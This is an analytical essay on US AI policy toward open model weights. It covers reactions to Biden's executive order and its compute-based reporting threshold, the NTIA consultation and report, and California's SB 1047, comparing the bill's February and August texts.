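President Biden's order also asked for separate advice on open weights in general. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy, and told it to consider voluntary, regulatory and international measures. The order mentions substantial security risks and substantial benefits to innovation, and names AI safety research as one field that might benefit. That wording could give open developers some reassurance, but the government had not ruled out requiring a licence to publish weights.

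### Researchers who approved

The day after Biden signed the order, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who studied large models at Stanford, published *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. Narayanan and Kapoor had published the case against licensing in June. The three thought the order was good news for openness on balance, mainly because it included neither licensing nor liability for developers, both of which they considered hostile to open release. They observed that every open model to date fell well below 10²⁶ operations, and concluded that the registry was not a deal-breaker.

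They doubted that a compute threshold, or any criterion fixed in advance, could determine how risky a particular model was, and they noted that someone could fine-tune an open model into something quite different without registering it. If reporting became burdensome, developers might keep their models just below the threshold, which would split the field into large laboratories that reported and everybody else. But they thought the reports, taken together, could give the government a better picture of the risks.

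Other parts of the order matched what they had asked for. They wanted the government to protect the targets of attacks rather than try to keep AI away from attackers. The order pushed suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers, and it pushed agencies to use AI to find flaws in important software. It also told regulators to watch for anticompetitive behaviour and started a pilot programme to share computing power with academics. Their main complaint was that the order did not require developers to disclose their training data or how people used their models.

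Narayanan and colleagues also saw that the registry might lead to licensing or liability. Critics of the order stressed this possibility, but Narayanan and colleagues treated it as one of several ways the registry might develop and preferred to wait and see what the agencies did.

Organisations concerned with discrimination and surveillance supported the order for reasons that had little to do with model weights. On 10 November, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and 19 other advocacy organisations wrote to Vice President Kamala Harris. They commended the order, although they distrusted the large technology companies at least as much as the open-source developers did, and thanked her for attending to present harms such as biased algorithms and faulty facial recognition over "industry-led talking points".

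### The letter to President Biden

By 3 November the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had sent the president a letter signed by its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack. Press Herald also named Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who had tweeted in response to the order that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Most of these people published models, built products on them or invested in companies that did.

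Colin McNamara, an engineer with 25 years in open-source software who also signed the letter, summarised it sympathetically in *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023). By his account, the signatories' main complaint was that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source development. They argued that people can find and repair faults in an open model in public, while faults in a closed one stay hidden, and that restrictions would leave AI to companies with a lot of capital. They asked the administration to keep talking to them and, unlike Lütke in his tweet, did not demand that AI go unregulated.

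The complaint about definitions was wrong about what companies had to do that November, because a model with tens of billions of parameters did not by itself require a company to report. But it was a reasonable warning about later rules. The Commerce Department could have lowered the reporting threshold a long way while staying within the definition, and the consultation on open weights applied to any model the definition covered, however little computation was used to train it.

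The signatories also falsely told the president that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the inability to see how a model reaches its conclusions. Researchers had made some progress on small parts of models, but nobody could explain the workings of a large one. Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in evidence to the British parliament. Carmack later said that he had not proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had helped to organise it, admitted that the claim was untrue. The error matters because Seger and colleagues gave this lack of understanding as one reason for caution about open release.

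Steven Sinofsky, who once ran the Windows division at Microsoft and had advised Andreessen Horowitz for years, defended the letter at greater length in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023). He asked readers to imagine that the government of the 1970s had been frightened of databases. Only IBM could have built large ones, under rules it had helped to write, and everyone else would have had to keep theirs small or accept burdens no new company could bear. The analogy fairly describes what a badly designed licence might do, but a company that crossed the order's threshold could carry on training as before once it had reported.

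Sinofsky also complained that the order's definition of AI would cover an ordinary spreadsheet that recommends buying or selling shares. He was right about the wording, which came from a 2020 law meant to fund AI research, but the order imposed no duties on spreadsheet makers. His comparison with the export controls on encryption is stronger, because secure online commerce might have developed much more slowly if the government had not loosened them. He thought the definition of a dual-use model made a similar fight over open models more likely.

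### The charge of regulatory capture

Sinofsky called the order a clear case of regulatory capture, meaning that established companies had shaped the rules to keep out competitors. Horowitz told Axios in February 2024 that parts of the order, including its treatment of open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024). Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned governments not to choose winners through rules only the largest firms could satisfy.

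The large companies had given opponents reason to be suspicious. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent body, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked senators for regulation in May. Altman now tweeted that the government should regulate the established companies working on powerful models but be careful not to harm competition.

The reporting rule is poor evidence of regulatory capture. For language models, it applied only to companies spending tens of millions of dollars on a single training run, which in practice meant the large laboratories. The threshold for biological models could cover much smaller companies, though not ones building rivals to ChatGPT. Bindu Reddy, who ran the AI company Abacus.AI and disliked the order, thought that if anything it was not good for OpenAI. Agustin Lebron, a trader quoted in Mowshowitz's collection,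 thought it made competition more even for anyone building a system below the threshold. The charge of capture becomes plausible only if the government later lowers the threshold or turns the reporting rule into a heavier requirement, and most of the serious argument about the order was about whether it would.

### Whether reporting would turn into restriction

Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory and now teaches and invests in AI, conceded that the order was not yet stifling start-ups or open source, but he thought it was a step in that direction. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", he wrote, so small companies without compliance departments would eventually cross a fixed threshold. He added that governments tend to make reporting requirements more burdensome over time. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, similarly feared that the government was on its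 way to regulating private individuals' computing.

Ng's first reason is sound, though the change takes longer than his image suggests. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten. A run of 10²⁶ operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would then cost about $2.2 million in 2034, which many start-ups but few individuals could afford.

Mowshowitz accepted the arithmetic but answered that, even if nobody ever raised the threshold, a company with a plainly harmless model could report in a line or two how much computation it was using, where, and which standard tests it had run. He added that the threshold might need to come down as algorithms improved. Both he and Ng expected 10²⁶ to become out of date, but Mowshowitz was worried about the dangerous models it would miss rather than the harmless ones it would cover, which were Ng's concern.

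Ng wanted the government to regulate applications instead, as Howard had argued in July. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, said that someone could mount a gun on a robot dog and use a program with fewer than 100 million parameters to make it recognise people of a particular ethnicity. His example shows that thresholds based on computation would miss some dangerous machines, which supporters of thresholds had never denied. It doesn't address general models running on private computers, where the application may be only a typed request.

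Many more people shared Ng's other concern, that reporting rules grow. Nabeel Qureshi, a technology writer, compared the order to the ethics boards that review medical research, which began with reasonable aims and became a serious obstacle to harmless studies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought agencies might gradually turn voluntary guidelines into back-door regulation. Brian Chau, who went on to lead a group opposing AI regulation, said reporting above a compute threshold was basically fine but objected to everything else the administration would use the registry for.

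Mowshowitz, a well-known supporter of the order, defended it partly by listing how little was in it, and told its critics that they were misdescribing it. But he also hoped it would lead to stricter rules, which could reinforce fears of a slippery slope. He wrote that the order was "absolutely a move to lay groundwork for regulating computing power", and he hoped that tests would become compulsory within a few years. When a critic said the order would ban large open models, he replied that it did not, but that he would favour such a ban if it came.

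One commenter under his post thought the order's vocabulary mattered more than its requirements. It is easy to write a new fire rule for restaurants because the law already defines restaurants. The order put model weights, training computation and large clusters into an official text, so anyone drafting a stricter rule could now refer to them. Both supporters and opponents of licensing could accept this argument, and it explains how a well-informed opponent could be alarmed by a rule that required almost nothing.

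Some of the alarm was poorly informed. David Johnston said that the government had limited the amount of mathematics Americans were allowed to do. Doshi offered at least $100,000 towards any lawsuit against an agency that tried to carry out the order. When someone asked him what he objected to, he said that regulating FLOP was the wrong strategy. An employee of Midjourney, an image-generation company with no obvious interest in defending the government, called the response of people who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible "totally unhinged". He wrote that a single report is nothing to a company spending $50 million on a training run.

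The order seems to have drawn people who had ignored the subject into the debate. Press Herald wrote that critics' concerns "ballooned" after Biden signed it. Casado told the paper that most engineers and entrepreneurs had watched the debate from a distance while they ran their companies, and that they realized from the order that regulation could come sooner than they expected. Ng said he regretted not having pushed back harder against talk of human extinction. By February, start-ups were sending people to meet lawmakers and officials in Washington, and Cohere had hired its first head of government relations.

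Some of the protesters, however, had already supported open release three months before the order. Meta (2023) lists Horowitz and Graham among the signatories of a statement supporting its open approach, which it published when it released Llama 2 in July 2023.

### Mozilla's statement and the British summit

Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October, the day after Biden signed the order. More than seventy people initially signed it, including LeCun and Ng. Readers could mistake the statement for a protest against the order because of its date.

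The statement was much more likely written for the British AI summit at Bletchley Park, which opened on 1 November, than in response to the order. A single day would have been very little time to read the order's 20,000 words, draft a reply and collect so many signatures. The statement names neither the order nor any licensing proposal. It addresses governments in general and criticises the belief that tight, proprietary control of the most capable models is the only way to protect society from large-scale harm. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warned that adopting the wrong regulation in a hurry could concentrate power.

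Mozilla's statement is in substance an argument against licensing, since the licensing proposals of 2023 would have produced the kind of control it criticises. It hardly applies to reporting, which does not reduce outsiders' access to a model. LeCun signed both the statement and the letter to Biden, but people who signed only the statement had said nothing against the order.

Ng carried a similar message to business and government leaders in San Francisco two weeks later. His *Keep Open Source Free* (2023) asked governments not to outlaw open-source software or stifle its development, and praised France and Germany for objecting to burdens on the builders of large models in the EU's AI Act. The order, the summit and the European law were all in dispute that autumn, so someone who became worried about open models in November 2023 could have been responding to any of them.

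### The NTIA consultation

NTIA ran the consultation on open weights. The year before, the Center for AI Safety had made its 10²³ proposal in response to the agency's questions about accountability. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, hosted the launch event. CDT had pressed the administration to issue the order and described itself as one of the most vocal groups to do so. According to CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2024), its speaker nevertheless said that open source still raised hard issues and that the administration was right to move carefully.

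NTIA published its questions on 26 February 2024 in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In the background section, NTIA warned that fine-tuning needed less and less computation, which made published models easier to misuse. It added that nobody monitors how these models are used, which might make it easier to produce intimate deepfakes and mass disinformation. These harms are more ordinary than the catastrophes that worried the safety groups, and much closer to what people were already doing with open models.

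On 25 March a large group of civil-society organisations and academics wrote to Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, in defence of openness. Their letter's contacts were at CDT and Mozilla. Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences, joined them and described the American consultation as a continuation of the argument over the EU's AI Act. In the version reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, the signatories ask the government to involve the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and scientific research as well as those that oversee national security.

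The footnotes suggest why the signatories felt some urgency. In the copy from the Open Source Initiative (2024), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, they cite two reports about the Commerce Department. In October 2023, *The Atlantic* wrote that the department was considering a "new blockade" on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs. In December, Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said publicly that he had a team working on what to do about large language models. Export controls mainly target rival states such as China, so people can support them without fearing runaway AI, and they could restrict the publication of weights just as effectively as a licence.

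The coalition united people who had disagreed about the order. CDT had campaigned for it, while R Street's Thierer had warned that it might put AI in a regulatory cage. They could work together because defending open weights doesn't commit anyone to a view on regulation in general. In a separate submission, CDT worried both that critical safety issues might go under-addressed and that the benefits of openness might be lost (CDT, 2024).

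The Abundance Institute (2024), whose Neil Chilson attacked the Center for AI Policy's bill a month later, objected that NTIA's questions tried to divide a continuous range of models, from closed to open, into two or more categories so that the government could assign each a level of risk. The objection has some merit, since a developer can offer a model through a website, lend the weights to selected researchers, or publish them with restrictions on use. But a developer cannot take back weights that anyone can download. That difference matters for policy, and a regulator can identify such releases without much difficulty.

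Safety groups also sent comments, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that by then wanted an international agreement to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. An organisation with that aim has little reason to support publishing frontier weights, since no later agreement could withdraw them.

NTIA received more than 300 comments. Nobody seems to have published a count by position, so it would be unsafe to claim that the public favoured one side by any particular margin. A count could also mislead, because a joint letter from dozens of organisations and a page from one hobbyist would each count as a single comment.

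### The July 2024 report

On 30 July 2024, a week after Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. NTIA wrote in its report that open weights bring more people and organisations into AI development, weaken the control of a few large companies and let users keep their data to themselves. It also listed possible damage to national security, safety, privacy and civil rights, whether through deliberate misuse or because nobody is clearly accountable.

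NTIA based its conclusion on marginal risk, the danger that publishing weights adds to what already exists. If an attacker can get the same help from a search engine or a closed chatbot, preventing the release does little to reduce the danger. By this standard, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to show that they would never be justified, so it recommended neither restrictions nor a permanent exemption.

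The report recommended monitoring in three stages. The government would first collect evidence by supporting research and tracking what the most advanced models could do, including closed ones. It would then compare the evidence with indicators of danger it had chosen in advance. If the indicators showed that the risks had grown, it would act, with options that included limiting access to a model's weights.

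Watching closed models is a sensible part of this plan because they had usually been somewhat ahead of open ones. If a closed model begins to give real help with a pathogen, the government has some warning before an open model can do the same. The plan fails if the gap is too short for officials to act, or if a foreign developer publishes the model. It also needs information about models before their release, which the order's reporting rule supplied. Anyone who opposed the rule but welcomed the NTIA report was therefore relying on a policy that would work much less well without the rule.

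The recommendation was close to the 2023 conclusion of Seger and colleagues, who declined to call existing models too risky and asked developers to prepare for later ones. It differed sharply from the Center for AI Safety's proposal to the same agency, which would have required a licence for Llama 2. The headline of O'Brien (2024), *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, included the qualification "for now at least".

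The open-source world mostly took the report as an endorsement. ITPro's *Open source AI just got a major seal of approval* quotes Amanda Brock, head of the British open-source association OpenUK. She complained that governments still had no settled definition of "open source AI", even though the EU's AI Act gave it exemptions, and that the press and Meta used the term too freely. Her complaint was about which developers should get the benefits of openness, a much less threatening question for them than whether they may publish at all.

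### Revocation

The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reporting quarterly, but did not finish it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months and had never led to a licence or a restriction on publishing weights. No model released in that time is publicly known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although companies also had to report planned training runs.

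The letter's organisers were no less critical of the order after it was revoked. In August 2025 *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast by Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), looked back on "executive orders that chilled innovation". Open models are a poor example of any such chill, because Meta went from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 405B, and published the weights without asking anyone's permission, while the order was in force.

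## California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill had the same main threshold as Executive Order 14110, 10²⁶ operations, but required developers above it to do much more than file a report. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Fortune (2024) named the youth organisation Encode Justice as one of SB 1047's sponsors, which in California are the outside groups that help write and promote a bill. Another was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Eight months earlier, the centre had supported licensing and suggested a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. SB 1047 required no licences and set a threshold a thousand times higher, so the centre was now asking for far less. Wiener called the bill light-touch. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice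 said he hadn't expected such a massive counter-offensive.

### The February and August texts

Wiener's original text was the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Under it, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, even after other people had modified it. A hazardous capability was the ability to make any of these much easier to bring about:

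- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model doing by itself what would be a crime if a person did it;
- other threats of comparable severity.

A developer that couldn't make the determination had to secure the weights, write a safety protocol, test the model and be able to shut it down, while one that could had few further duties. The version that the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the determination and gave all covered developers the same duties under a looser standard. They had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a term that covered roughly the same list of disasters.

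| | February text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance on benchmarks | More than 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million |
| Derivative models | Every copy, however heavily modified | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million, makes a new covered model |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives held by "a person", unless the developer has made a safety determination | Training runs, and the copies and derivatives the developer controls |
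| State body | Frontier Model Division, able to charge fees | Board of Frontier Models, which approves another agency's rules |
| Liability | Responsible for hazardous abilities it cannot reasonably exclude | Responsible for failing to take reasonable care |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of development cost, then 30; perjury for a false safety certificate | Up to 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30, if the violation does harm or threatens the public |

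The benchmark clause made the February definition hard to apply. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained with well under 10²⁶ operations, but a lawyer could have argued that it performed like a model above that threshold. As algorithms improved, the clause would also have covered smaller and smaller training runs. That was useful to anyone worried about dangerous abilities becoming cheap to develop, but bad for small developers.

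The August text had a cost test instead. At Heim and Koessler's favourable price, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million. The bill used average cloud prices, which were probably higher, so the cost test and the FLOP threshold may have been close together in 2024. They would have moved apart later if the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, since $100 million would then buy about 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 2034. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the FLOP threshold each year, but it could not have changed the dollar figure, which rose only with inflation. Universities and volunteer groups would therefore have had a lasting exemption. The Center for AI Policy adopted the same kind of exemption in its 2025 bill, with a limit ten times higher.

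The February text applied the shutdown duty to copies on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Because "a person" could mean anybody, developers of open models feared that they would have to shut down copies on strangers' computers, though the drafters may have meant only the developer. The August text limited the duty to machines and copies that the developer controls, so a company that had published its weights could comply by turning off its own servers.

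The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certificates, issued safety standards and advised the governor on when to declare an emergency over AI. That summer, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed putting the Division under a new board and letting it change the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. The final text removed the Division and kept the board, with nine members, including one from the open-source community. It also required developers to consider official guidance but no longer to follow it.

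### Why critics compared it to licensing

SB 1047 required no licence, and neither version of the bill let an official approve or reject a model in advance. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) said so explicitly in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and added that the bill relied on companies' own risk assessments. If the state thought a developer had misjudged the danger, the attorney general had to go to court and prove it.

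Opponents who treated the bill as licensing were describing its effect. In June 2024, Howard came close to calling it licensing when he compared controls on AI models to a 1501 papal order requiring printers to get the church's permission before publishing books. The February text partly supported the comparison. A developer that couldn't make the safety determination had to follow the Division's guidance and could not start training while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. Developers also had to certify a determination to the Division and might have to pay it a fee. An early coalition letter on the R Street Institute's website conceded that the bill wouldn't ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

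A developer who wanted to publish weights but couldn't rule out a hazardous capability was in much the same position as one refused a licence, because the bill offered no practical way to release the model. The August text made the bill much less like a licensing scheme by removing the ban on starting to train, the fees and the certificate. A developer still had to publish its safety protocol and send a copy to the attorney general before training, but it did not have to wait for a response. It still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

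In one respect, a licence would have suited developers better than SB 1047. A licensed developer knows that its release is legal, but under SB 1047 a developer might learn years later that a jury thought its precautions unreasonable. Andrew Ng, who also opposed licensing, complained about this uncertainty in July. It could discourage people from publishing models even though the bill didn't require a licence.

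### A published model that somebody else fine-tunes

Suppose a company spends $140 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights. A volunteer removes the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for $200. Another company spends $28 million fine-tuning the model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Later, criminals use the volunteer's version to attack a power grid and do $600 million of damage.

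| | February text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Had to exclude a hazardous capability even after expert fine-tuning, or else prevent the misuse of derivatives | Had to test for the risks of modification, take reasonable care, and not publish if an unreasonable risk remained |
| The volunteer | Almost no duties | No duties |
| The second company | Almost no duties, because its model is still a derivative | All the duties of a developer, because it has made a new covered model |

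Under the February text, an original developer that had made a safety determination after careful testing could publish the model and would have a good defence if the model were later used in an attack. The determination would not protect a developer that had ignored a foreseeable risk. The bill counted a risk as foreseeable if, for example, the developer of a comparable model or the federal AI Safety Institute had identified it by the time of release.

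If the company could not make the determination, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent anyone from using the model, or a derivative, to cause a catastrophe. It also had to set requirements for people who built derivatives. A company can do this for customers who use the model on its servers, but once it publishes the weights, it can only write terms of use, which criminals would ignore. The bill therefore held the original developer responsible for derivatives it could not control, whether a volunteer's work or another company's $28 million project.

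The August text divided responsibility more sensibly. The second company had to test its own version, write its own protocol and hire its own auditor. The state could still sue the original developer over the volunteer's version, but it had to show that the developer had not taken reasonable care. The developer would probably have won if it had fine-tuned the model as an attacker would and found that the model gave no serious help with attacking a power grid. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If the developer lost, the civil penalty for a first violation could reach $14 million, a tenth of its computing bill, and the damages could be much larger.

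The final text also had a drafting problem. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, the volunteer's $200 version is neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. At Heim and Koessler's price, the definition would include only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $21 million, which hardly anyone does. The legislature can't have meant to leave out the cheapest way of removing safeguards. The bill elsewhere required developers to test for the effects of later modifications and directed courts to interpret it liberally, so the original developer should not have counted on the gap.

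SB 1047 would have required a developer to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year for as long as its model stayed in public use or available to the public. Developers of open models could have had to file these statements indefinitely, because weights stay available once published, whereas a company can retire a chatbot. The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit. The expense would have been tolerable for a company that had spent more than $100 million on a model, but it would have given the company a small reason to keep the weights private.

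### The objections of open-source developers and academics

Some critics of the bill wanted particular clauses changed, while others thought no law should regulate the release of a model.

Many opponents of the bill wrote about liability for other people's conduct. Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the current period of AI research. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill*, Li (2024) argued that no developer, least of all a new programmer or a start-up, can predict every use of a model. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made a similar point in a joint letter of 8 August (Mozilla, 2024). They wrote that the maker of a word processor can't give an assurance that nobody will type a ransom note with it.

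The comparison with a word processor is a good argument against requiring developers to guarantee an outcome, and the draft that critics were addressing still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. It is a weaker argument against a duty of reasonable care, which the legislature adopted later that month, because courts already expect manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse without expecting them to prevent all of it. Li's description of the bill also left out the important condition that an original developer was not liable merely because somebody misused its model.

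Li feared that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might delete. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities launched by IBM and Meta, had objected to the same duty in May. Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked how a developer could shut down copies that other people had downloaded. This was a serious fault in the February text, and the final shutdown clause fixed it. The February text also let a court order the deletion of a model's weights after harm or an imminent threat.

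The alliance also explained why the safety determination was of little use to open developers. A model counted as hazardous if outside experts could fine-tune it to have a hazardous ability, and the alliance thought fine-tuning could introduce almost any ability. That overstates what fine-tuning can do for a weak model, but a developer would have had to judge this before training, when it had no model to test. The alliance conceded that nobody had published a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but it feared that the bill would keep open models from advancing beyond their 2024 level.

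Ng (2024), in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, was more worried about developers' personal risk. He asked how a team could swear under penalty of perjury to the nature and size of the harms its model might cause when leading researchers did not know. He expected some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others to stop releasing their best work. He wrote that the Frontier Model Division could charge fees and change the threshold at which it supervised fine-tuning, so even small teams might need auditors. He also thought the division's small board would be an easy target for lobbying.

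In their joint letter, Mozilla and the other two signatories shared his concern about the Division's discretion. They expected start-ups and academics to exceed the threshold soon, and asked the legislature to require the Division to update it regularly in consultation with the open-source community.

Howard mainly objected to regulating the release of models at all, but his June essay also questioned the bill's wording. The draft defined an AI model as a system that works out how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A base model, a language model not yet adapted for a purpose, only predicts missing words. Howard concluded that the bill might not cover base models, and so might cover hardly any large models. He argued that if the legislature corrected this, the bill would block every open frontier model.

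Howard's reading of the definition seems strained, since text on a screen can influence a virtual environment. But the committee staff took him seriously. Howard added a note saying that, according to the Assembly's privacy committee, the drafters had intended the definition for whole systems, as he recommended. He proposed that the bill cover any deployed system whose models had together used more computation than the threshold, which shows that he was willing to accept a compute threshold if it applied to deployment.

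Howard also dismissed an early concession by Wiener, who had announced that developers would not be responsible for versions of their models that others had fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of the original computation. Fine-tuning rarely comes near that figure, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly all fine-tuned versions. It rarely comes near the final threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations either, although the standard of reasonable care makes this matter less. Howard warned that restricting open models would make AI safety a partisan issue, because conservative states would react against Californian control.

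Li devoted a third of her case to universities. Students learn by studying open weights, she wrote, and would suffer if companies stopped publishing them. She accepted that academic models fell below the bill's threshold but thought more public investment might lift them above it. The threshold was $100 million of computation for a single model, so that was a distant prospect in 2024. Her point about students was stronger, because academics who never train a large model may still depend on someone else releasing one.

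Researchers and students at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a separate statement opposing the bill. The state chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, quotes parts of the statement (CalChamber 2024). The signatories expected the bill to discourage the release of open models. They called AI risk forecasting and capability assessment unscientific, and thought the exemptions for open models were too short-lived. Amendments could make an exemption last longer, and the cost test largely did, but they could not satisfy someone who thought the science needed for a safety test didn't exist.

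Some elected Democrats shared these doubts. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Democrats on the committee later warned the speaker of the Assembly in a letter that developers would have an incentive to keep their most capable models closed. Wiener admitted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

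### The academics who supported it

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thought the bill was close to the least that California could do. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, also signed their letter of 7 August. Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which had defended open weights in NTIA's consultation that spring, so it was possible to support the bill without opposing open publication.

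Bengio and colleagues argued that catastrophic risks were probable and significant enough to justify testing, and that some might arrive within years. They did not trust voluntary promises, because companies have strong incentives to break them. Large developers had already promised many of the precautions that the bill required, so Bengio and colleagues thought it would mainly hold companies to those promises. They particularly valued its protection for employees who report dangers. They responded to warnings that start-ups would leave California by saying that the bill applied to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based.

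They also wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument holds fairly well for damages, since nobody has to pay for a catastrophe that never happens, but less well for the audits and protocols, which cost money regardless. It also doesn't reassure a developer who fears that a jury will wrongly blame its model for an attack.

*Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu and colleagues, 2024) dealt more directly with open weights. The signatories, who included many doctoral students at Berkeley, wrote that they disagreed about the risks and the bill but all wanted Newsom to sign it. Many of them worked with open models every day and valued them for safety research. They accepted that the bill might make companies think harder before publishing weights, but said this would not be a bad thing. Researchers in other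 fields sometimes decide that some work is too dangerous, and nobody can take back published weights.

The bill's supporters also had an answer to Howard and Ng, who wanted the law to regulate applications. They argued that when a malicious person uses a general model to do massive damage, there is no clear application to regulate. The state can punish the attacker afterwards, but someone who intends to kill thousands of people is unlikely to fear a product regulation. The developer is the only other party who could have prevented the harm, so they thought it should bear some of the cost if it had been careless. This is a good argument for the rare disasters that the bill addressed, though it would be a poor one for everyday misuse such as spam, which the bill did not cover.

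The letter's summary of the bill was a little too favourable. Its signatories wrote that a developer would owe damages only if its model had caused or enabled mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something equally serious. But the penalty clause also covered violations that led to ordinary injury, property damage or theft, so a developer whose poor security let someone steal the weights could have faced a penalty even if no such disaster followed.

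### After the amendments

The August amendments met most of Ng's specific objections. They removed the perjury clause, the Frontier Model Division and the fees, and ensured that nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning could become the developer of a covered model. They kept the word "reasonable", so they did not resolve his worry about juries. After the veto, Ng (2024) published *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, which begins "We won!" He still called the bill confusing, but his main complaint was that it regulated technology instead of applications. He attributed such laws to "science fiction narratives" that some people used to advance their agendas.

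Ng comes closest of the critics to being a committed opponent, since he kept opposing the bill after the legislature removed what he called its most pernicious mechanisms. But he had argued since 2023 that governments should regulate applications, and no amendment addressed that objection. His continued opposition is consistent with a settled view about technology, and there is no sign that he would have supported SB 1047 if Wiener had introduced the August text in February.

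The joint letter is a better test, because its signatories said they wanted to improve the bill. They had asked for four things.

| Request in the joint letter | August text |
|---|---|
| Define "reasonable assurance" | Replaced it with reasonable care and listed what courts should consider |
| Stop requiring developers to certify outcomes they cannot control | Required care and a yearly statement, but kept duties concerning derivatives |
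| Make the regulator update the thresholds after consultation | Required yearly updates, with input from academics, industry and the open-source community |
| Broaden the definition of open source | Removed the definition |

On 30 August, the day after the bill passed, Mozilla still warned of serious harms to open source. It had received much of what it asked for in its earlier joint letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which strongly supported effective AI regulation. But the letter had also called for changes to the bill's fundamental structure to spread responsibility between model developers and deployers. The August text did this only for very expensive fine-tuning, so Mozilla still had a real objection. Mozilla published the 30 August update in its own name, so it does not show what EleutherAI or Hugging Face thought by then.

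The AI Alliance got less of what it wanted from the amendments. It had asked for a workable exemption from the main duties, obligations limited to what developers control, and explicit exceptions for open source. The legislature abolished the exemption, limited some of the obligations, and created no exceptions for open source. Before the veto, the AI Alliance wrote that its concerns from May remained. Its short statement did not discuss the amendments, so it is hard to tell whether the members had weighed them.

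The February version of the bill told the state to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which the joint letter praised. The final text only set up a group to write a plan for the cluster, which made the bill less attractive to academics. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight organisations, most of them business groups or supporters of free markets, complained that CalCompute was now "a mere feasibility study".

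Howard's essay, Li's article and the University of California statement all came before the main August amendments, so they are not evidence of what Howard, Li or the university thought of the final text. Ng named Li and her Stanford institute, who had been in contact with politicians, among those who helped defeat the bill. None of the open-source critics who commented on the amended version supported it.

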